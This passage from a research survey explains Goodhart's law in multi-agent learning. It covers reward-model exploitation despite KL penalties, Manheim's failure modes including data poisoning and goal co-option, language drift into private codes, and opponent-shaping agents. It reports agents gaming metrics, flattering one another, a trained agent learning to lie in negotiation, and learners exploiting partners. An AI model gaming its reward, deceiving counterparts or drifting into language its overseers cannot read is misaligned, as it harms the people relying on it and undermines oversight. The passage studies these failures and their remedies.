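Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The designers set an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards and stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. Here the angle is about 63 degrees, which makes the threshold 2. The proxy gains about 2.24 per unit on the straight stretch but only 0.71 on the slide, so training stops at (1, 2), the best point on the path. The rule is cautious and can stop training too early. If the true reward had been y, which lies closer to the proxy, continuing along the slide would have doubled it from 2 to 4.

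The researchers tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the world. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often real systems fail.

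The guarantee also assumes a single learner. The shape of the polytope depends on the transition probabilities, which change during training if the agent's partner is also learning. A stopping point that was safe for the old shape may not be safe for the new one.

### Rare but very large errors

The result of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, that very large errors can make a measure harmful if they are common enough, has a simple explanation. Suppose the chance of an error of size x falls in proportion to x^(−β), a power law, and only options with a measure of at least m pass. For a high enough bar, options with true value g then have an average measure of

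m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

This expression falls as g rises. With β = 6 and a bar of 10, options worth 0 that pass have an average measure of 12.5, while those worth 1 average 12.25. A worse option needs a larger error to pass, and with power-law errors it tends to exceed the bar by more.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether a common safeguard helps. Developers often train language models to please a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

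Σ over x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original probability of an output x and P(x) the new one. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely. The policy can collect an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality.

For example, suppose that under the original policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new policy produces errors above 1,000 in one per cent of its outputs and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by at least 10, and the new policy's divergence from the original is about 0.08. If the new policy instead produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 outputs, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015.

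The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty then raises quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, and most of the samples looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score unusually high. A model that produced their best result one per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These findings are reassuring about those reward models, although errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

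El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops can create heavy tails. In their simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences shift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They do not regard such a simple example as compelling evidence, but it does show that when a user's preferences respond to recommendations, choosing the version with the highest measure can give a poor result even if the measure correlates well with the goal.

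Later theory has mostly studied a single optimiser. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses "benign" Goodhart, in which extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error and optimisation remains useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. A less capable agent with the same rough proxy can still improve on the status quo.

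### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) extended the classification to several agents. It focuses on cases where an agent that could have done well harms its own results because of what others do. These failures can happen without anyone intending harm, and whether or not the agents are learning.

In **accidental steering**, several agents together push a system into conditions that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one version, which Manheim calls group overoptimisation, a metric tracks the goal up to a threshold that no agent can cross alone but that their combined effect crosses. In a closely related model of his that is easier to calculate with, each agent's metric is its own contribution. The shared goal equals the total contribution up to the threshold and the negative of the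 total beyond it, apart from a constant, which is zero here. In this example, the threshold is 10 and each agent contributes 4.

| Agents contributing | Metric of each | Total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | −12 |

A developer who tests any of these agents alone, or any two together, will see both the metric and the goal rise. The third agent is no different from the others, and its own metric is still 4 after the collapse. Limiting each agent to a third of the threshold would prevent the failure with three agents, but adding a fourth at the same limit would bring the total to 13.3, above the threshold of 10.

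Manheim's example is fishing fleets in separate regions, each of which sees only its local stock while the whole population nears collapse. He notes that uncoordinated agents are likely to find it easier and more rewarding to change something no other agent is already changing. They then act on different parts of the system, where they are less likely to notice one another, and so may steer the system by accident. He also mentions the fly book on Amazon as a runaway interaction between very simple agents.

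In a **coordination failure**, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and use their remaining money to exploit it. Suppose two agents start with 10 units of money each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to exploit it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Scientists similarly lose research time when they spend it competing for grants.

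In adversarial optimisation, an opponent looks for situations that its victim models badly. For example, if the victim chooses the option with the highest reading, the opponent can steer it towards cases where the readings are mostly noise. Similarly, a chess engine can pick the openings its opponent plays worst.

**Input spoofing and filtering** is the data-poisoning failure mode. Spoofing adds false evidence to the victim's training data, and filtering hides true evidence. Suppose all 100 buyers of a product would review it honestly, 60 of them positively. Adding 100 fake positive reviews raises the positive share from 60 to 80 per cent. Discouraging 30 of the unhappy buyers from writing reviews would instead raise it to 86 per cent. A check for fake reviews would catch the spoofing but not the filtering, because the reviews left after filtering are all genuine.

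Financial markets have both kinds. Traders can place orders that they intend to cancel, which is illegal, or make real trades in private venues, which keeps those trades out of the data that other traders' models use. An opponent can also exploit a victim that chooses its own training data by planting examples that look especially informative.

Manheim describes this mode in terms of an opponent, but filtering can happen without bad intentions. In the climbing game, each agent soon stopped choosing the action that was best if both chose it, so the other agent no longer experienced the cases that would have shown that action's value.

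In **goal co-option**, the opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite the victim's reward, intercept its outputs or change the labels in its training data.

Manheim supports the list with toy models and examples, not experiments, so it doesn't show how often each failure occurs. He calls it conceptually complete, although in his earlier draft he doubted that it was exhaustive or free of overlap. He also changed the boundaries between the two versions, classing the exploitation of quirks in a victim's goal function as goal co-option in the draft and as adversarial optimisation in the paper.

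The list also leaves out a case that is very important for coupled learning, in which people validate a system partly on data it helped to produce. Manheim's example is a model that predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations. Police then patrol those areas more and find more crime there, and the new records go back into training. He considers this failure particularly likely in self-play, where a system's mistakes can return to it as feedback.

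### Where Goodhart's law applies to coupled learning

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, warn that training several agents together may worsen the failures Goodhart's law describes, because the agents can respond to one another before a regulator can step in. They see an early sign of this in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value. Researchers can test the broader idea that all drift between learners is a form of Goodhart's law by letting the agents in Manheim's threshold model learn.

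Each of the three agents can contribute anything from 0 to 4. Each assumes that the others will repeat their last contributions and chooses its best reply. All three start at 4.

| What each agent maximises | All adjust at once | One adjusts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own contribution (the proxy) | Total stays at 12, goal at −12 | Total stays at 12, goal at −12 |
| The shared goal itself | Total alternates between 12 and 6, goal between −12 and 6 | Total settles at 10, goal at 10 |

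When the agents maximise the proxy, the order in which they update makes no difference. They never see the damage, and this is an ordinary Goodhart failure. When they maximise the true goal, each agent sees that the other two supply 8 and cuts its own contribution to 2. If all three do this together, the total drops to 6. Each then sees room for more, they all return to 4, and the cycle repeats. The cycle comes from simultaneous learning and stops if the agents take turns. It isn't a Goodhart failure, because the agents are maximising the goal itself, and an engineer who treated it as one would look for a better reward when the reward is already perfect.

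The law does apply when another learner's behaviour forms part of the proxy. Suppose agent 1 writes answers and agent 2, also in training, grades them. Agent 1's score is then

M = G(θ₁) + ξ(θ₁, θ₂),

the true quality of its answers plus the grader's error. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents that it evaluates. This fits a frozen grader well. θ₂ is then constant, and agent 1 faces the single-optimiser problem. If the grader learns from agent 1's answers, however, the error changes as agent 1 trains. A grader that picks up the writer's habits may come to reward them, and M can rise while G stays where it was. Both the proxy and the coupling are then at fault, and an engineer may have to deal with both.

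According to *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), when a team of agents evolves together, its score may rise without any gain in ability because the agents game the metric, flatter one another or lose diversity. The researchers therefore report results on tasks kept out of training and monitor what the agents send one another. Held-out tasks can expose an inflated score, but they would show no inflation in the three agents that swing between 12 and 6, because their score is accurate in every round.

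## Agents trained together that stop making sense to others, 2017 to 2020

Two agents can also score well on held-out tasks by really solving them, even though nobody else can work with them. Researchers saw this in the late 2010s when they trained agents that had already learned to write English together on a task. The agents got better at the task, but their English became ungrammatical and its words lost their usual meanings. This is called language drift, a form of policy drift in which the policy is a way of using words.

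### Two objects and two words

According to Brandizzi's *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), the best-known game in research on communication between agents goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. In a very small version, a speaker sees a cat or a dog and sends the word "cat" or "dog". A listener gets the word and picks an animal. Both agents earn 1 if the listener picks the animal the speaker saw, and 0 otherwise.

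| | Listener follows English | Listener swaps the words |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker follows English | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker swaps the words | 0 | 1 |

The pair fails every time if only one agent swaps the two words, but earns the same reward as before if both do. The reward therefore depends on whether the agents agree with each other, not on whether they use the words with their English meanings. A person who replaced the listener in a swapped pair would always pick the wrong animal.

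Suppose the speaker uses the English word with probability p and the listener reads it in the English way with probability q. The pair succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Raising p changes this at the rate 2q − 1, so the speaker gains by using the English word less often whenever the listener misreads it more than half the time. The same reasoning applies to the listener, whose rate is 2p − 1. In the table below, the speaker starts with fair English and the listener with poor English, and each repeatedly adds a quarter of its rate to its probability.

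| Update | Speaker uses the English word | Listener reads it as English | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 53% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 60% |
| 3 | 19% | 14% | 73% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

Success more than doubles, but the speaker stops using English. Unlike the players in matching pennies, the two agents push each other in the same direction, so they settle.

Pretraining both agents to use good English may not prevent drift, because a real vocabulary has thousands of words that a given task hardly uses. Without those words, the pair would move towards perfect English, and pretraining should be enough protection. Suppose the speaker can also say "cup", and a few experiments teach the listener to pick the cat when it hears "cup". Any mixture of "cat" and "cup" now earns the full reward, so the speaker can drift between them without losing reward.

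When agents invent their own code, the reward does little to determine what the messages mean. In the 2026 paper *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, messages raised success on a joint task from 0.325 to 0.900, but no two of the ten training runs produced the same meanings.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) taught agents to negotiate in English. Two agents divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, with the values adding up to 10, and both score nothing if they fail to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. One of them then practised against the other, with its own score as the reward.

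The researchers kept the second agent frozen because updating both agents had moved their language away from human language. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four on the reward. They give no measurements from the runs in which both agents learned, so the paper is an early report of drift rather than a test of it.

| Agent | Score against the imitating agent | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
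|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against its practice partner, a frozen imitating agent, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Agents trained or programmed to pursue their score tended to keep rewording the same demand, which worked better on the imitating agent than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. The practice partner was a poor proxy for a human negotiator, and since only one agent was learning, this is an ordinary Goodhart failure.

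### From French to German through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift directly in a translation game between two agents. The first agent translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German without seeing the French. Both started as ordinary translation models trained on TED talks, then learned together on captions of photographs. The second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received, and the first received a higher reward when the second gave the correct German a higher probability. The researchers used the correct English captions only for measurement, comparing the first agent's English with them using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a translation and a reference.

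The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The first agent described an old man in a black jacket looking at the table as "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The German output was nearly right, but had a shirt in place of the jacket. In one run, the agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have formed the link while learning together, much like "cup" for the cat.

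The agents' gain from drifting is less clear. When only the second agent learned, the German score still reached 22.37, so changing the English added about 2 of the 8 points. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) repeated the game with a different way of passing the reward back to the first agent. The German score rose by 5.3 points with that agent frozen. With both learning, it rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2.

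Both causes of failure are present here. The proxy was incomplete because the designers wanted readable English but didn't reward it. This omission mattered because the agents were learning together. If the second agent had stayed frozen, it would have had no reason to take "punk" to mean a child, and the first would probably have earned no reward for writing it.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

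BLEU doesn't distinguish bad grammar from wrong meaning. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) separated the two in a game with cartoon scenes, in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick out the one described.

- **Structural drift** is a loss of grammar and fluency. The researchers measured it by the log probability of a message under an ordinary language model, where values nearer zero mean more normal English. A speaker that had learned to write captions scored about −9. After training on the reward alone it wrote "it is camping camping", went on repeating the word, and scored −442.
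- **Semantic drift** is a loss of literal meaning, as when a speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. The measure here is the probability of the message given the picture.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what the trained listener takes from a message and what a person takes from it. As a rough measure, the researchers subtracted human success from the trained listener's success.

The results below are for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing succeeds half of the time.

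| Speaker | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Writes captions, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Writes captions, then trains on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving its original English | 79% | 69% |
| Learns only to choose among 20 captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that scored best in training was useless to people. The caption writer also performed worse with people after ordinary reward training than before it.

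Pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds. Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When they trained only the part that chooses the caption, the listener succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When they also trained both agents' image-recognition networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener picked the right one, perhaps because the pair had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat, while a person could only guess. The four-point fall is small, but no check of grammar or accuracy would have detected it.

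### Overcooked

Private conventions also form among agents that don't send each other messages. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for a shared reward. One agent learned by self-play, another learned within a population of agents, and a third learned by playing with a model of human play fitted to recorded games between people.

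Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, where the partner was a second human model, probably because real people learn to adapt to a rigid agent.

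In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had only used the top one, and they waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. As with the negotiators, training used success with the training partner as a proxy for success with people. But this partner was learning too, so the pair could settle on any habit that worked for both.

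Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why self-play, which had by then beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft, could fail in a kitchen game. An agent gains when an opponent makes a mistake but loses when a partner does. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best move and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points with a partner who plans the same way, but gets 1 if the partner chooses differently.

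The researchers considered another explanation, that the human model was more erratic and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely because the population-trained agent and a planning program had the same trouble, but they did not rule it out.

Some agents trained by self-play do work well with unfamiliar partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. Driving may leave less room for arbitrary habits than kitchen tasks do. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where earlier self-play agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams that mixed two language models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between 14.9 and 11.3, the averages the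 models reached with copies of themselves. That evidence is preliminary, and neither model had trained with a partner for the experiment, so neither had formed habits that only a training partner would understand.

### Four remedies

**A penalty for leaving the original model** mainly keeps the English well formed. Lazaridou and colleagues penalized the speaker in proportion to the KL divergence between its current and original English. The log probability of its messages recovered from −442 to about −12, but success with people rose only from 62 to 69 per cent, still short of the 78 per cent before reward training. Lee and colleagues gave a bonus for messages to which a language model assigned high probability. They point out that this bonus doesn't depend on meaning, so two agents could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion and still receive it. Their agents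 also began to overuse quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text and rare in captions.

The penalty is still in use. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains one model as both proposer and solver and penalizes it for diverging from the starting model.

Lee and colleagues preserved meaning through visual grounding, giving the first agent a further bonus when a separate image model could match its English message to the photograph. The table shows results with both bonuses, using a language model trained on Wikipedia.

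| Bonus during joint training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Matching the photograph | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Grounding alone did little for the English score, but combining it with the fluency bonus gave the best result, and the researchers found no more cases like "punk" for "child". The German also improved, so the agents had nothing to gain from their private code. But the method needs a picture for every sentence and cannot check anything the picture doesn't show.

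**Periodic imitation** preserves regular patterns. Seeded iterated learning, the method of Lu and colleagues, repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher, and train the teacher with its partner on the task for a while.
2. Let the teacher write messages for many examples.
3. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, and start again from the new student.

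With so little training, the student tends to learn the teacher's consistent patterns and miss its oddities. After most rounds, the student's English was more probable than the teacher's. In the translation game, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English stayed at its pretrained level.

In a simpler signalling game, imitation kept disrupting the task training when the first step was too short, and the teacher had already drifted when it was too long. The method also did not improve meaning, measured by how often an image model could find the right photograph. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated at once while the task score kept rising.

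The older form of this remedy is to mix human examples into joint training, as the negotiation study did. Lu and colleagues found that giving the human examples a low weight produced a good German score but let the English drift. Raising the weight preserved the English slightly better than their own method did, but lowered the German score by up to 3.6 points.

**Varied partners** preserve whatever the partners have in common. In the game with the cat and the dog, suppose the speaker plays 30 per cent of its rounds with a listener that always reads English. With the same starting point and step size as in the table, both learners now end up at English, because the fixed listener acts as outside data. Another design changes the partners before they can share a habit. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) trains a speaker with three listeners at once and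 resets all three every 40 passes through the data, so the speaker's messages must suit a beginner.

Training with many partners helps only if the partners differ from each other. The population in the first Overcooked study used a single network design, and training repeatedly replaced its worst members with altered copies of the best. *PopGen* (2026) describes several later methods that increase variety. Fictitious Co-Play adds half-trained versions of each partner to cover a range of skill, and CoMeDi adds partners that cooperate badly with the existing ones so that the population includes incompatible habits.

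Even these partners all learn to maximize the task reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice. Every practice partner cooks onions, so the agent spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agent did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar agents and with models of human players, and the tests also included 73 people.

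### Language models in 2026

Language drift can also occur in a single model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only for a correct final answer. Such a model is both speaker and listener, because it writes the reasoning and then reads it to produce the answer. The reward again does not determine what the words mean.

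Researchers trained three small models on school mathematics, each five times by reward and five times by imitating worked solutions. To measure drift, they had other models predict the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, which fits the researchers' view that drift comes with learning something new. Reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than imitation-trained copies, which suggests that each run had drifted in a different direction.

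Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. This is compatible with the translation game, where agents held closer to English did better at German, because the proof concerns the best possible model and the translation results concern the models that training produced. The drift in the proof can also come entirely from growing certainty about the answers, with no change in the wording of the reasoning. The experiments used one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each model trained alone, so the experiments cannot show how much a second learner would add.

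Conventions can shift even when nobody updates the models. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language models played a signalling game and kept notes between rounds. Some speakers reassigned old codes to new objects, which made the listener's experience useless and lowered the pair's accuracy in later rounds. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that the language of such agents changes only when they are under pressure to communicate more effectively.

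## Learners that gain by changing what others learn, 2017 to 2026

When the two translation agents came to use "punk" for a child, each changed what the other learned as a side effect of raising its own score. In other cases a learner can gain by changing what others learn, and whether it does so depends partly on how its designers train it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

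In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A recommender that learns only from the current click has a hidden incentive to drive readers away, because its training does not connect the headline it shows today with who visits later.

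### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. However, if the prediction for one number is above 0.5, the other number loses all its randomness at the next step. With squared error, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average error per step but removes the error due to the other number's variance, so it reduces total error in the long run if that variance is above 0.25. A learner that minimises only the current error does not account for this benefit, because it comes one step later.

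The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The designers want a short-sighted agent, so they set the discount factor to zero, and the agent passes the test if it defects.

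Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every few steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed. Each learner's own updates still favoured defection, but learners that happened to cooperate earned higher rewards, so they were more likely to be copied.

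Q-learning revealed the incentive even with a discount factor of zero and no population, failing the second test in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that rarely switches actions mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, so cooperation looks better in its records than it is. Without a hand-picked first memory and first state, however, the agent always learned to defect.

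The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among the copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although agents in the smallest populations with the most frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Rotation did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers grow more interested in whatever the recommender puts at the top, and those who like it come back more often, so the audience changes under any recommender. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change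 for the same accuracy, and rotating them made no significant difference to this. Krueger and colleagues think rotation is unsuitable here because the audiences drift apart, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another.

The designers used the same score with and without population-based training. It was an incomplete proxy from the start, since they wanted better predictions about the existing readers, but the gap between the score and that goal mattered only once they added population-based training.

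### Differentiating through another learner's next step

In 2017 researchers had already built an agent that influences another's learning on purpose. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from two ordinary learners. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total reward and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) agent 2's. An ordinary agent 1 climbs its own reward and treats θ₂ as fixed:

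new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ is the step size. But agent 2 is about to take a step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂. An agent using the new method, known as LOLA, therefore tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that step. If the step is small,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.

The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because agent 2 learns from games against agent 1. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant for simplicity, gives

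new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in agent 2's policy would help agent 1, and the mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next step.

In matching pennies, where x and y are again the distances of the two players' chances of heads from one half, LOLA changes the matcher's rate from 4y to 4y − 16ηx and the other player's from −4x to −4x − 16ηy. The new terms pull each player back towards one half, because the opponent would learn to exploit a lopsided policy. With δ and η both at 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 13 per cent per update, whereas it grows by 16 per cent for ordinary learners. The steps must still be small, because with δ and η both at 0.25 the players circle at a constant distance.

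In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner, which pushes the partner's next update towards cooperation. LOLA's added term rewards the agent for this effect on its partner's learning. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round over 50 runs, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents' behaviour was consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time.

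A further experiment mixed the learning rules.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Expects a LOLA opponent | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent gains by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, whether the other agent uses ordinary learning or LOLA. An ordinary learner also gains when the other agent uses LOLA, though less than the LOLA agent does.

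These agents could read each other's parameters. LOLA worked less well when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. In a game where a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they could read parameters, but only about 60 per cent were when they had to estimate them. LOLA also assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped, and notes that LOLA can leave a resting point that would otherwise be stable. According to *LOQA* (2024), one successor combines LOLA with a more stable update that has strong convergence guarantees.

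Another successor, M-FOS (2022), works without a model of the opponent. It treats each of the opponent's updates as a move in a longer game and learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to updates that benefit it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that its agents rediscovered zero-determinant extortion, a strategy theorists had found only in 2012. The extortioner cooperates just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, and keeps most of the gain.

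### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to a language model with about two billion parameters. Two copies of the model play five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the ordinary learner, updates after every episode. The other, the shaper, sees a running count of all past outcomes and updates only after the fifth episode, so its training rewards it for what the ordinary learner has learned in between.

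| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often, then cut back while its opponent went on cooperating, and finally took almost everything. The opponent could have secured a reward of at least 1 per round by always defecting. Because it did badly on its own exact reward, the failure came from coupled learning rather than from a proxy. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting together, the same method moved pairs that usually settled on the worse outcome to the better one. The experiments cover one small model and games with two actions per player.

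Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three of their games, even when the models had started out fairly cooperative. LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for models of this size. They used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. If A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, the method replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

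A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) · Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k).

If agent 1 has done well lately, the sum is positive and the update favours actions that help agent 2. If it has done badly, the update favours actions that hurt agent 2. In one game, two agents exchange messages and then divide coins worth ten times as much to one agent as to the other.

| What the model trained on | Average reward with its own kind | Average reward against a greedy agent |
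|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Its own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

A greedy partner can exploit agents trained on the sum of both rewards, while agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperate somewhat less but are better protected. Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against frozen opponents. The new agent learned to lie about who valued the coins more when it played OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, but learned to cooperate when it played an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. Advantage Alignment is not yet dependable, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy play and all three runs on a different model broke down. It also needs the other agent's advantages during training, which a competitor is unlikely to share.

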